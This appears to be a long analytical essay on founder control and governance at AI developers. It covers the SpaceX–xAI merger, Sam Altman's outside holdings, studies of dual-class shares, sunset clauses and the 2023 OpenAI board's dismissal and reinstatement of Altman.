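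It also ignores risk aversion. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company may be more cautious than investors who spread their money across many. Bebchuk and Kastiel mention the argument that selling shares could bring the founder's attitude to risk closer to that of other investors, but they think weak incentives and entrenchment outweigh this benefit. The public may prefer the more cautious founder, at least where an accident that hurt outsiders would also ruin the company.

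The Anthropic founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and the effect on this calculation depends on how much a founder values the charity's money. The pledge changes nothing if the founder values that money as much as his or her own. If the founder places no value on it, the effective stake falls from 1.3% to a fifth of that, or less than 0.3%. The loss that this founder would accept for a private benefit of $0.5 billion then rises from about $38 billion to almost $190 billion.

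Some founders who pledge to give away their shares may value further gains more because of the pledge. Another billion dollars does little for a person who is already very rich, but it could pay for a great deal of medicine or research. A founder who thinks this way has a sincere reason to want a high share price, and therefore to launch a profitable product. The pledge is evidence against greed, but a founder who makes it may still want profit. Until the founders hand over the shares, a reviewer should ask whether the pledge binds them, when the gifts will happen and who will choose the recipients.

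Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, they lose no more money when it gets worse. This weakens even a sole owner's incentive to prevent such disasters.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a product with a 99% chance of adding $10 billion to its value and a 1% chance of doing $3 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $30 billion, but the owner can lose only the $100 billion the company is worth, so launching has an expected gain of $8.9 billion for the owner. An owner who cared only about money would launch the product. The owner's expected loss from the damage is $1 billion, about three cents for each dollar of expected harm, and it would be less if the victims couldn't prove their case.

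Bebchuk and colleagues found a similar problem in companies with heavy debts. If one person owns all the stock and can extract private benefits before the company fails, and both projects carry the same risk of failure, the company's chance of survival replaces *a* in the formula. An owner who expects a 90% chance of failure is then as tempted as a controller with a 10% stake. Lenders know this and write conditions into their loans, but people hurt by an accident never had the chance to negotiate.

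When SpaceX bought xAI, it added another layer of legal protection by keeping xAI as a separate subsidiary. This helps to shield SpaceX from xAI's debts and lawsuits, according to NDTV's *The Sale Of xAI Comes With Tax, Financial And Legal Benefits*. At the time, European authorities were investigating X, the social network that xAI owns, over accusations that its Grok chatbot had spread sexualised fake images of real women and children. Valor, which leases equipment to xAI, has a guarantee of payment from SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries, but the people in those images do not.

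### SpaceX and xAI: one man on both sides

On 2 February 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX had acquired xAI (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). He controlled both companies. The all-stock deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company.

A leader's private benefit from a deal like this depends on their stake in each company. Suppose xAI was really worth $125 billion and SpaceX the full $1 trillion. xAI's owners would have put in $125 billion and received a fifth of the combined $1,125 billion, or $225 billion, which is a transfer of $100 billion from SpaceX's owners. Musk would have gained $10 billion if his stake in xAI was ten percentage points larger than his stake in SpaceX, and lost $10 billion if it was ten points smaller. The first thing to ask for is therefore his exact holdings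 on the day the two sides set the price.

Judging by recent prices, the terms do not appear to have favoured xAI. BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO* (2026) reports that the latest sale of existing SpaceX shares valued the company at $800 billion, and a January funding round valued xAI at $230 billion. At those valuations, xAI's owners would have received 22% of the combined company instead of 20%.

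The more serious doubt is whether xAI's own price reflected its value. Ngày Nay's *Canh bạc của Elon Musk*, a Vietnamese article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month and had revenue of a few hundred million dollars in 2025, while SpaceX's was $16 billion. One xAI investor admitted that the valuations rested mainly on faith in Musk. Some investors thought xAI's shareholders gained more from the deal, because xAI would have struggled to compete alone.

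Musk also stood to gain in a way other SpaceX shareholders did not, whatever the size of his stakes in the two companies, because the merger kept his AI venture competitive. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions in debt and well-funded rivals. Supporters argue that the merger makes business sense because SpaceX can launch data centres into orbit and connect them through its Starlink satellites. The merger may have both rescued xAI and been good for SpaceX. SpaceX's later success on the stock market doesn't settle whether the merger helped its shareholders, because nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without xAI.

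Each company had its own law firm, but that is less reassuring when the same person controls both clients. The heads of three large public pension systems complained to Musk in May 2026 that SpaceX had completed the purchase before it had public shareholders or an independent committee process, CNA reports. They asked for independent approval of any future deals with his other companies. As likely buyers of SpaceX stock, they stood to benefit from stronger shareholder rights, but an independent committee is an ordinary request.

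SpaceX has set up a special committee of directors to consider a merger with Tesla, and Tesla has formed a committee on its relationship with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology business, puts Musk's share of Tesla's votes at 20%. If his economic stake there is about the same, it is less than half his stake in SpaceX, and he would gain about $2.2 billion for every $10 billion that the merger price shifted from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's. Tesla's shareholders therefore have more reason to worry about the price than SpaceX's do.

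The law will do little to discourage SpaceX's directors and officers from making a bad bargain. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus, states that under Texas law the directors and officers of a listed company are not liable for a transaction solely because they had an interest in it. A shareholder would have to overcome a presumption of good faith and prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

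### Altman's outside holdings

Sam Altman had no direct equity in OpenAI as of April 2026, and his salary in 2024 was $66,000, according to Mint's *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line*. He has stakes in hundreds of startups and has used some of them as security for a line of credit. In the model, his *a* is zero, because he loses nothing through OpenAI shares when the company loses value. *B*/*a* therefore has no upper limit, and any private benefit could change his decision.

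One of Altman's largest holdings is in Helion, a company trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. He invested $375 million in it in 2021. When Helion began to run short of cash, he proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its January 2025 valuation. Some employees who considered the idea doubted the technology would work. Others stayed out of an internal chat channel about it because they feared their messages would end up in court.

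OpenAI refused to invest in Helion but agreed to a deal that gives it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion has cited that contract to investors. The deal may be a good one for OpenAI, which needs power and isn't obliged to buy any from Helion. But it could raise the value of Altman's stake even if Helion never delivers any electricity. Without OpenAI's money, Helion sought $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion.

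新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese account of American press reports, puts Sam Altman's stake in Helion at $4.1 billion or more after the company raised money at a $15.5 billion valuation. The article is sensational and second-hand, so the figure needs checking against the original documents. If it is roughly right, Altman owns about a quarter of Helion, and a $35 billion valuation would have added about $5 billion to his wealth on paper.

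Giving the chief executive stock, which is how boards usually try to solve this kind of problem, would barely have helped here. If Altman had owned 2% of OpenAI and the whole $500 million had been wasted, he would have lost $10 million, a tiny amount next to a private benefit of $5 billion. When the private benefit is that large, only someone else's refusal to approve the decision can protect the company.

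Recusal takes away a leader's vote but not the influence that comes from being everyone's boss. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 and said he would "still be recused from negotiations" because of his financial interest, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) notes that he had no part in formal decisions on Helion but still pushed for the investment. OpenAI's refusal shows that its staff or directors could resist his influence at least once.

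Besides Helion, Altman also proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office had a stake. Most of these conflicts threaten OpenAI's investors more than the public. But the public also has reason to care if his holdings are concentrated in companies that sell power and chips for AI, because those companies gain when OpenAI expands its computing quickly, even if the expansion is unsafe or unprofitable.

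### What a reviewer should ask to see

Nobody can measure *B* or *w* to the dollar, but some documents would narrow them down.

- **The leader's real exposure.** This is the stake after subtracting charitable pledges, shares not yet earned and anything the leader has hedged. Musk agreed not to sell or hedge his SpaceX shares for 366 days after the prospectus without the consent of the bank Goldman Sachs. His exposure should be checked again when that ends in mid-2027.
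- **Outside interests.** The list should cover the leader's spouse and family office, give the size of each holding and show every contract or negotiation with the company. OpenAI's board strengthened its policy on such conflicts after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 but has never published the details, so the policy itself belongs on the list.
- **The history of any deal with the leader on both sides.** A reviewer needs to know who first proposed it, who negotiated the price, which directors abstained and whether anyone without a stake could have refused. An independent valuation should have reached the board before the vote.
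- **What happened to the purchase afterwards.** Investors have complained that SpaceX's filing did not discuss testing xAI's assets for impairment, an unexpected fall in value that a company must record in its accounts, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The test, or the reason for not doing one, would help to show whether SpaceX overpaid.
- **The estimate of harm to outsiders.** For a model release, this means the written assessment that directors had before they decided, along with the revenue the company expected to lose by waiting. If nobody wrote one, the leader decided without a figure for *H*.

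## What the record of similar companies shows about performance

The incentive model predicts that a controller with a small stake will waste more of a company's value than one with a large stake. Economists have tested versions of this prediction on thousands of companies and mostly found that a company is worth more when its controller owns more of it. It is less clear whether extra votes themselves reduce a company's value. Recent studies suggest that their effect changes as a company ages.

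Most of this research relies on Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. It is a rough measure for an AI developer because accounts record little of the knowledge that makes such a company valuable.

### Evidence that a wide wedge costs shareholders money

Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, studied 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies, using ownership data from 1996. They traced each company's ownership back to its ultimate shareholders. If a family owned 11% of company A, and A owned 21% of company B, they counted the family as controlling 11% of B but owning only about 2% of it. Companies' market value relative to their assets was higher when the largest shareholder's economic stake was larger, and lower when that shareholder's control exceeded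 the stake. This discount generally grew with the gap between control and stake.

Few of these companies had dual-class shares, and the link between such shares and lower value was not statistically significant on its own. The discount also depended on who was in control. It appeared at family companies and to some extent at state-controlled ones, but it was not significant where the main owner was a financial institution or a company with scattered shareholders. Claessens and colleagues suggest that managers in those cases have fewer ways to divert benefits to themselves. If so, shareholders may have less to fear from a body like Anthropic's Trust than from a founder with the same power.

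In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled a comprehensive list of US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. In simple comparisons, company value was higher where insiders held more cash-flow rights and lower where they held more votes.

Companies don't adopt dual-class shares at random, however, so Gompers and colleagues looked for traits that predict such shares without affecting value in any other way. One was a company name that includes a person's name. Adams and Ferreira object that this also signals the presence of a founder or family, which can affect value directly. With this imperfect correction, the estimated harm from greater voting power almost entirely lost statistical significance, while the estimated benefit of a larger ownership stake mostly remained.

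Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked for the ways in which the money might be lost. They used 503 US dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003 and divided the insiders' share of the votes by their share of the cash-flow rights. As this ratio rose:

- a dollar of the company's cash was worth less to outside shareholders;
- the chief executive was paid more;
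- acquisitions destroyed shareholder value more often, and the company was less likely to drop a deal that the market disliked;
- capital spending added less to shareholder value.

All four patterns were stronger where insiders held more than half the votes. But the ratio of insiders' votes to their stock rises both when they gain votes and when they sell stock, so small stakes could explain the results entirely. Adams and Ferreira made a similar objection to much of the literature in 2008 and repeat it in their 2026 survey. A small economic stake is therefore a better-supported warning sign than a large number of votes.

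### An early advantage that fades

*The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that had similar assets and profits and listed within two years of them. According to Adams and Ferreira's account, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20 at the end of the listing year, against 2.81 for their pairs, a premium of about 14%. The premium lasted through the sixth year and then became a discount of about 0.2.

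Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the early premium. The later discount appeared mainly at companies where the gap between insiders' voting power and their ownership had widened, usually because insiders had sold shares but kept their votes.

Companies that change their share structure provide stronger evidence, because researchers can compare the same company before and after. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019), a working paper rebuilt and extended in August 2026, tracks 186 US companies that switched from single-class to dual-class shares between 1971 and 2022. Before the switch, their q moved in parallel with that of companies that stayed single-class. In the year of the switch, it rose by 0.21, which is worth $2.1 billion to a company with $10 billion of assets. The gain mostly lasted for five years but had essentially disappeared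 by the tenth.

Share prices around the announcements followed a similar pattern. When a company that had been public for 12 years or less announced dual-class shares, its stock beat the market by an average of 2.9% over about a week. For companies that had been public longer, the average was 3.5 percentage points lower, slightly below the market's return.

Kim and colleagues explain the early gain with a bargaining problem. A founder may spend years building something that is worth little outside the company, and the shareholders can then dismiss the founder and keep it. A founder who expects this will put less into the work. Permanent control removes that fear, but over the years the founder becomes more entrenched and takes more private benefits, which gradually reduces the gain.

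Adams and Ferreira report that Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in Belgium before the Second World War. In the 1930s the Belgian stock exchange marked dual-class companies with asterisks to shame them, and in 1934 parliament abolished the structure. Companies that had been dual-class from the start showed little reaction, but those that had adopted the structure later lost value when the asterisks appeared and gained value when the ban came. However, the late adopters were not necessarily old companies, and it is hard to isolate the effect of a law that affects every company at once.

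These results are mildly reassuring about shareholder value over the next five years or so at companies as new to the stock market as SpaceX and Anthropic. They provide much less evidence about later years. There are also three complications.

Researchers count a company's age from its stock market listing, so SpaceX counts as new even though Musk founded it in 2002. Much of the case for early founder control depends on outsiders knowing little about a young business, but they already know a good deal about SpaceX's rockets, though less about its AI. Musk is also in his mid-fifties, older than the founders whose companies earned the premium.

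The bargaining problem may also be milder in AI. Kim and colleagues found that the gain in value came mainly in industries where workers and equipment can't easily move to other companies. AI researchers often change employers, and the same chips can train any company's models. If that makes a founder's work easier to use elsewhere, permanent control should add less value.

Finally, none of these studies examined an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which founders and a trust share control.

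### Good returns and more patents

Defenders of founder control can point to stock returns. Lichtenberg reports Ritter's figures for the first three years after listing, covering technology companies that went public from 1980 onwards. Companies with dual-class shares beat similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed similar stocks by 2.4 points. A few very large winners can raise an average like this, so the median would be worth checking. The three years also fall within the period when Cremers and his co-authors found that dual-class companies perform best.

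Other studies of returns have less dramatic results. Gompers and colleagues found that returns on dual-class companies did not differ reliably from what their risk would predict. Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that holders of low-vote shares in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than investors in single-class companies without family control. They interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk that the family will exploit outsiders, but it could equally reflect talented founders.

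Shareholders can earn good returns even when a controller wastes some of the company's value. Suppose a share would be worth $100 in a well-run company, but investors expect the controller to waste a tenth of that, so they pay $90. If the controller wastes that much, investors earn a normal return, and the founder who sold them the shares has borne the cost by receiving $10 less per share. If the controller wastes less than they expected, investors earn an unusually high return, even though the share is still worth less than $100.

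Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) studied 2,622 US listings of the 1990s and found that dual-class companies sold at lower prices relative to their earnings, both at the listing and in each of the next five years, but that their later returns were not abnormally low. Valuations are therefore more useful for judging whether unequal votes reduce a company's value, and returns for judging whether investors paid a fair price.

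The evidence on innovation is more favourable to founders. Kim and colleagues found that citations to a company's patents in later patents rose after it switched to dual-class shares and kept rising, then fell if it switched back. Most of the increase came from companies producing cited patents for the first time. Two earlier comparisons between companies, by Liang, Park and Zhang (2022) and by Baran, Forst and Via (2023), also linked unequal voting with more patents. Patents are an incomplete measure of progress in AI because a developer may prefer to keep a training method secret.

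### Why the studies disagree

Founders whose companies have good prospects can demand more control. Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) examined nearly 6,000 US listings and found that founders kept control more often when private capital was plentiful, presumably because they could threaten not to list. If founders of the most promising companies are also the most likely to keep control, dual-class shares will appear to improve performance even if they contribute nothing. Cremers and his co-authors accept that this could explain part of the early premium they found for dual-class companies.

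Kim and colleagues try to rule out the possibility that companies that switched to dual-class shares would have gained value anyway. They checked that these companies and their comparison group moved in parallel before the switch. They also used the fact that in the early 1980s the New York Stock Exchange still banned dual-class shares and its rivals did not. Companies stuck on that exchange show what might have happened to similar companies elsewhere if they had not switched. Tobin's q rose by about 0.28 at the companies that switched. But there were only 22 of them, and a founder who privately knew that a product was about to succeed might have chosen that moment to demand control.

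The main comparison also leaves out companies that gave their founders control and failed within two years, because a company had to exist for two years before and after the switch to be included. The problem is worse when people argue from famous examples. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, 2026) defends dual-class shares by citing Dell, Berkshire Hathaway and Alphabet, which are among the most successful companies in the world. A fair test would also need to include dual-class companies that have been forgotten.

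The companies have also changed, so much of the older evidence is about companies quite unlike SpaceX or Meta. In Gompers and colleagues' data, the best predictor of dual-class shares was a person's name in the company's name, followed by being in the media business. Many dual-class listings of the 1990s were subsidiaries that a parent company was selling off. Field and Lowry (2022), which Adams and Ferreira also review, found that only about a third of dual-class listings from 1988 to 2017 were founder firms. In nearly 60% of them, the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes.

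In their September 2026 survey, Adams and Ferreira conclude that the evidence on value remains inconclusive, but they discuss the 2019 version of Kim's work, not the rebuilt one with before-and-after comparisons. The new results strengthen the case that founder control helps at first and that the benefit fades, but they give weaker support for a later penalty. In the same data, a simple comparison by age shows dual-class companies falling significantly behind only about 50 years after listing, far later than the seventh year that Cremers and his co-authors found.

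### Reading one company against the record

The table compares three AI companies with the average company in the study of cash, pay and acquisitions. It uses the ownership estimates from the section on votes and board seats.

| Company and controller | Year listed | Votes | Economic stake | Wedge, in points | Votes ÷ stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average US dual-class company, 1995–2003 | – | 67% | 39% | 28 | 1.7 |
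| SpaceX, Musk | 2026 | 85% | 42% | 43 | 2.0 |
| Meta, Zuckerberg now | 2012 | 60% | 13% | 47 | 4.6 |
| Meta, if he sells all his Class C | 2012 | 60% | 6.5% | 54 | 9.2 |
| Anthropic, seven founders now | 2026 | 61% | 9% | 52 | 6.8 |
| Anthropic, after they give away 80% | 2026 | 52% | 1.8% | 50 | 29 |

The last row assumes that the new owners vote the donated shares themselves. The gift would slightly narrow the founders' wedge but more than quadruple their ratio of votes to stake. A reviewer who tracks only the wedge would miss this change, so it is better to track the ratio, or simply the stake. Anthropic's ratio is already about four times the old average, so any prediction based on the companies behind that average is uncertain.

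Meta has been public for 14 years, so the unfavourable findings about older dual-class companies fit it best. Zuckerberg's new share plan would widen the gap between his voting power and his economic stake at the stage when Cremers and colleagues found that such widening was associated with a valuation discount. Kim and colleagues found that older dual-class companies with weak sales growth were slower to adjust their investment to their opportunities than single-class companies were. If Meta's growth stalls, a reviewer should check whether it cuts projects that are no longer promising.

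The usual test of an acquisition is to subtract the market's return from the buyer's in the days around the announcement. Nobody could do this when SpaceX bought xAI, because neither company had listed shares, but it would be possible for a merger with Tesla. If SpaceX's stock fell 4% while the market rose 1%, the abnormal return would be −5%, or about $88 billion at the $1.77 trillion valuation of its listing. Investors can misjudge a deal, so one week's fall would be weak evidence that the deal was bad. The board's response would be more informative, especially if it went ahead without explaining why it thought investors were wrong.

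SpaceX raised more than $85 billion when it listed. A reviewer can compare the uses listed in the prospectus with later cash-flow statements. A company about to build data centres can reasonably hold a lot of cash, but it is a bad sign if the money stays idle for years or goes to projects the prospectus never mentioned, particularly those that benefit the controller's other companies.

### Harm that never reaches the share price

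Almost all of these studies measure a company's value to its shareholders, and none measures catastrophic harm to outsiders. By these measures, an AI company whose stock fell after it delayed a profitable model for safety testing would perform worse than one whose stock rose after an early release, unless harm from that release later cost the company money. Patent counts are also ambiguous, because an invention can make a system more capable without making it safer.

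More data of the same kind would not solve this. A disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year will usually be missing from a ten-year record, even if the controller's decisions doubled the risk. Studies of pollution and bank risk are more relevant, because they cover harms that have happened often enough for researchers to count.

Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) studied 142 established US companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. According to Adams and Ferreira, when insiders then sold at least 2% of the company's equity, profits and capital spending rose, and earnings that had been steadier than the industry's became about as volatile. The insiders apparently took more risk once they had less of their own money at stake, which is consistent with the argument that founders with their whole fortune in one company tend to be cautious.

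## Testing whether leaders can be removed

Founder control seems to benefit shareholders mostly in the early years, so it matters whether anyone can dismiss a founder later. A reviewer can find out by asking the following four questions in order.

1. Who may dismiss the chief executive?
2. Who may dismiss the people who hold that power?
3. What ends the special votes or appointment rights?
4. Must the leader consent at any of these steps?

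At a company with one class of shares and no large holder, the board can dismiss the chief executive and shareholders can replace the board. There are no special rights to end, and the leader's consent is never necessary. At Meta, directors can dismiss Zuckerberg, but he can use his votes to replace them and get his job back, so his consent matters when shareholders choose the board. He would still have to overrule his board in public, which might embarrass him or alarm investors.

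### SpaceX: consent from the first step

Under the charter described in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chairman, and he holds about 94% of them. In their *Letter to SpaceX*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, the heads of three public pension systems, wrote that his removal would "as a mathematical matter, require his own vote".

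This clause goes further than most founders' control because it stops SpaceX's directors from dismissing Musk in the first place, rather than leaving him to replace them afterwards. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) quotes Bebchuk as saying that the clause is "not common", because the decision to remove a chief executive usually belongs to the board and controllers rely on their power to replace the board.

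Musk can also dismiss most of the directors. Class B holders elect 51% of the board, rounded up, and can remove those directors without giving a reason. They can do this by written consent, with no meeting or advance notice, so Musk could replace a majority of the board by signing a document. To call a special meeting, other shareholders would need to hold at least half of the stock entitled to vote on their proposal.

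The filing's rules on converting Class B shares set no end date. The class keeps its right to elect most of the board as long as a single Class B share exists, and SpaceX may issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Class B shares sold by other holders become ordinary Class A stock unless Musk buys them (Axios, *Musk declares himself CEO for life*, 2026), so his share of the class will tend to rise.

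Selling every share he has earned would not necessarily make Musk removable either. He could still cast nearly 80% of the Class B votes with his 1.3 billion conditional shares, because other people own only roughly 355 million Class B shares, about 6% of the class.

Musk's death might not end the arrangement, because Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they pass to family members or certain trusts. The clause that protects the chief executive's job names only Musk, but his heirs could still choose most of the directors. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) points out that the prospectus does not identify the heirs or trustees who would take over. It also asks whether investors can be sure that Musk, at 54, will still be the right leader at 74 or 84.

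SpaceX cannot dismiss Musk without his consent, but he has not committed to spending any set amount of time there. Bebchuk and Kastiel note that he had the same freedom at Tesla and spent months on his purchase of Twitter and later on DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

### Anthropic: a removable chief executive and a lasting founders' vote

*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's board can dismiss Dario Amodei and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the board's seven directors. No published term requires Amodei's consent to his dismissal. If those four directors agreed, they could dismiss him even if all seven founders objected, and the founders could not vote them out.

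One of the Trust's four appointments requires further approval, which could weaken its power to remove leaders. If the founders or their allies can withhold that approval, the Trust can be sure of appointing only three directors, one short of a majority. A reviewer should find the approval clause in the charter before relying on the Trust to remove anyone.

The founders' power is in the general vote, where any four of the seven can decide how their company, Founder LLC, votes the Class F share. Protos notes that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC and has no say in that decision.

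Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that summarised the final prospectus. When the founders can't agree, the share follows the votes of Class A holders, but only if enough of them vote. The founders themselves own about 22% of that class. If all seven founders vote, they can't tie on a yes-or-no question, so a deadlock would require an abstention, a departure or a choice among several candidates.

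Founders need to keep only a small part of their stock to keep a say. Lichtenberg says each can give away 98% of it, which implies a minimum of about 2%. For a founder with 240 million shares, that is 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offering price and amounting to less than 0.03% of Anthropic.

The process of ending the Class F share starts once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews, Anthropic then takes the share back, without paying for it, after another 450 days. The special vote could therefore last about a year and a half after the fifth founder leaves. The reviewer should check who directs the vote during that time.

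As founders leave, fewer of them are needed for a majority. If the rule stays the same, three founders could control a group of five, and two could control a group of three. Control looks most widely shared on the day of the listing, but two people could eventually direct more than half of the general vote.

KSL reports that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats on such a staggered board come up for election each year, and Delaware law prevents shareholders from removing its directors mid-term without cause unless the charter allows it. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so public shareholders would slowly gain control of three seats but still not choose most of the board. They would have more influence than now, but could not remove Amodei's successor by themselves.

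### Three kinds of sunset clause

A sunset clause, which puts a time limit on extra votes, settles the third question before anyone is arguing about a particular leader. The three pension officials asked SpaceX to adopt one or to give every share one vote, according to the office of the New York City Comptroller. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents large investors, also wrote to SpaceX and called "one share, one vote" a bedrock principle.

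**A time limit** ends the special votes after a fixed number of years. The argument for it is that a founder's abilities and a company's needs both change. The Council says in The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) that a "founder-knows-best approach" can leave executives blind to the need for a new strategy. The founder can stay on after the limit but has to persuade other shareholders.

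A founder can avoid a time limit by using the special votes to repeal it, or by merging the company into a new one with a different charter. The time limit is therefore much stronger if only holders of one-vote shares can extend it and if it also covers a successor company.

The evidence for time limits is mostly indirect. The early gains that Cremers, Kim and their co-authors found at dual-class companies faded within about ten years. Belgium's 1934 ban, which was close to a forced sunset, raised the value of companies that had been late to adopt unequal votes. But in Kim's data, patent citations fell after companies gave up dual-class shares. These results make permanent control hard to justify on shareholder value alone, but they do not show when it should end.

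**A minimum stake** directly targets the incentive problem by ending the special votes when the holder owns too little of the company. A very low minimum, or one stated as a fixed number of shares, as at Palantir, can make the clause nearly useless. Counting shares that the leader has not earned, or has hedged against a fall in price, would also defeat the purpose.

This kind of clause has better support than the others because ownership studies consistently link small stakes to lower company value. But those studies compared companies with different stakes, which is weaker evidence than testing what happens when a clause takes effect. A founder close to the minimum might also avoid losing control by refusing to issue shares the company needs.

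**Ending a founder's control at death or departure** stops it from passing to people whom investors never chose. It also prevents a founder from leaving the job and running the company through a weak successor. Exceptions for family trusts can defeat the clause. A founder can also avoid it by keeping a title without doing the work, so the clause should define departure by the work the founder actually does. The evidence for this clause is the thinnest of the three. The discount that Claessens and colleagues found at family companies in East Asia could reflect control by heirs, but it could equally come from founders who were still in charge.

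The table applies an example of each clause to three companies. None of them has adopted these exact terms.

| Company | Seven years after listing | Minimum stake of 10% | Death or departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Ends in 2033 | Musk could sell about three-quarters of his stake first | Heirs would get ordinary votes |
| Meta | Would have ended in 2019 | Ends if Zuckerberg sells much of his new Class C stock | Zuckerberg's heirs would get ordinary votes |
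| Anthropic | Ends in 2033 | Founders are already at or below it together | Would need a rule for a group of seven |

Under the minimum-stake rule, Anthropic's founders would lose control sooner if they kept their promise to give shares away than if they broke it. That might suit an investor who wants the founders to have money at risk, but it would punish them for giving to charity.

### Do founders need uninterrupted control?

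Founders and their supporters argue against all three kinds of clause on the grounds that permanent control frees a founder from the fear that shareholders will take over a long project halfway. A time limit could bring that fear back, and a founder with two years of control left might drop a ten-year project or rush it. Anthropic makes a related claim when it describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of its mission. Mint reports that SpaceX describes Musk as a driving force behind its success.

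Defenders of time limits can accept almost all of this. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that even if Musk is by far the best leader for SpaceX now, he may not always be. A founder who is still doing well should be able to win a vote, as Musk has done at Tesla, which has had one vote per share since it listed in 2010. The two sides disagree about whether shareholders can recognise a good long-term project before it pays off. If they usually can't, a time limit will end some valuable projects, but if they usually can, permanent control mostly protects founders whose projects are failing.

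Letting founders keep control for a long but fixed period, with a vote by the other shareholders on whether to extend it, would meet much of the founders' objection. It would not settle whether the public should want a founder's control to end, because at an AI company that control could pass to investors who care less about safety than the founder does.

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

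OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had none of these protections in November 2023 and was easy to remove by the standard of the four questions. A nonprofit board controlled the company, investors could not vote its directors out, and Altman held neither equity nor voting control. The directors also had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to Time, under a structure that Altman had helped design.

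On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and partner, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal.

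Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, left the board. Stokel-Walker writes that most of the directors responsible for the dismissal left as he came back.

Altman's power came from several sources, and a reviewer should examine each of them separately.

The first was the staff, because OpenAI's value depended on people who knew how to train and run its models. Without them, the board would have controlled very little. Many employees also held valuable equity in OpenAI, which was worth more than $80 billion, and a mass departure could have ruined the company. It is unclear from the letter how much of their support came from loyalty to Altman, concern for their money or anger at the board.

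Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable by promising to hire them together. Without that offer, hundreds of people looking for jobs separately might have hesitated or scattered among rivals. Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but it could still put pressure on the board because it could help rebuild the team elsewhere.

The other investors had less direct power. They could not remove the directors, but they could refuse to provide the additional money OpenAI would need. Employees also learned from the investors' pressure that the company's funders expected Altman to return.

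The board made all of this worse by explaining so little. It accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" but gave no example, so employees had to weigh the accusation against what they knew of him themselves. More specific accusations came out after the fight was over. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. In a deposition in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo on Altman for the independent directors.

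Both were on the losing side, so their accounts deserve some caution. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, but he notes that the details remain contested. The directors may have had legal reasons to say little, and nobody can know whether a fuller statement would have kept the staff. But they had no account ready that employees could check, and they lost the argument within a weekend.

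The board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not make its decision last. The dismissal may have been a mistake that the staff corrected, but the test still needs a fifth question: **could the company keep working after dismissing this person?** A good answer would include a successor whom senior staff already trust, a written case for the dismissal that directors could publish the same day, and partners with no easy way to hire the whole team.

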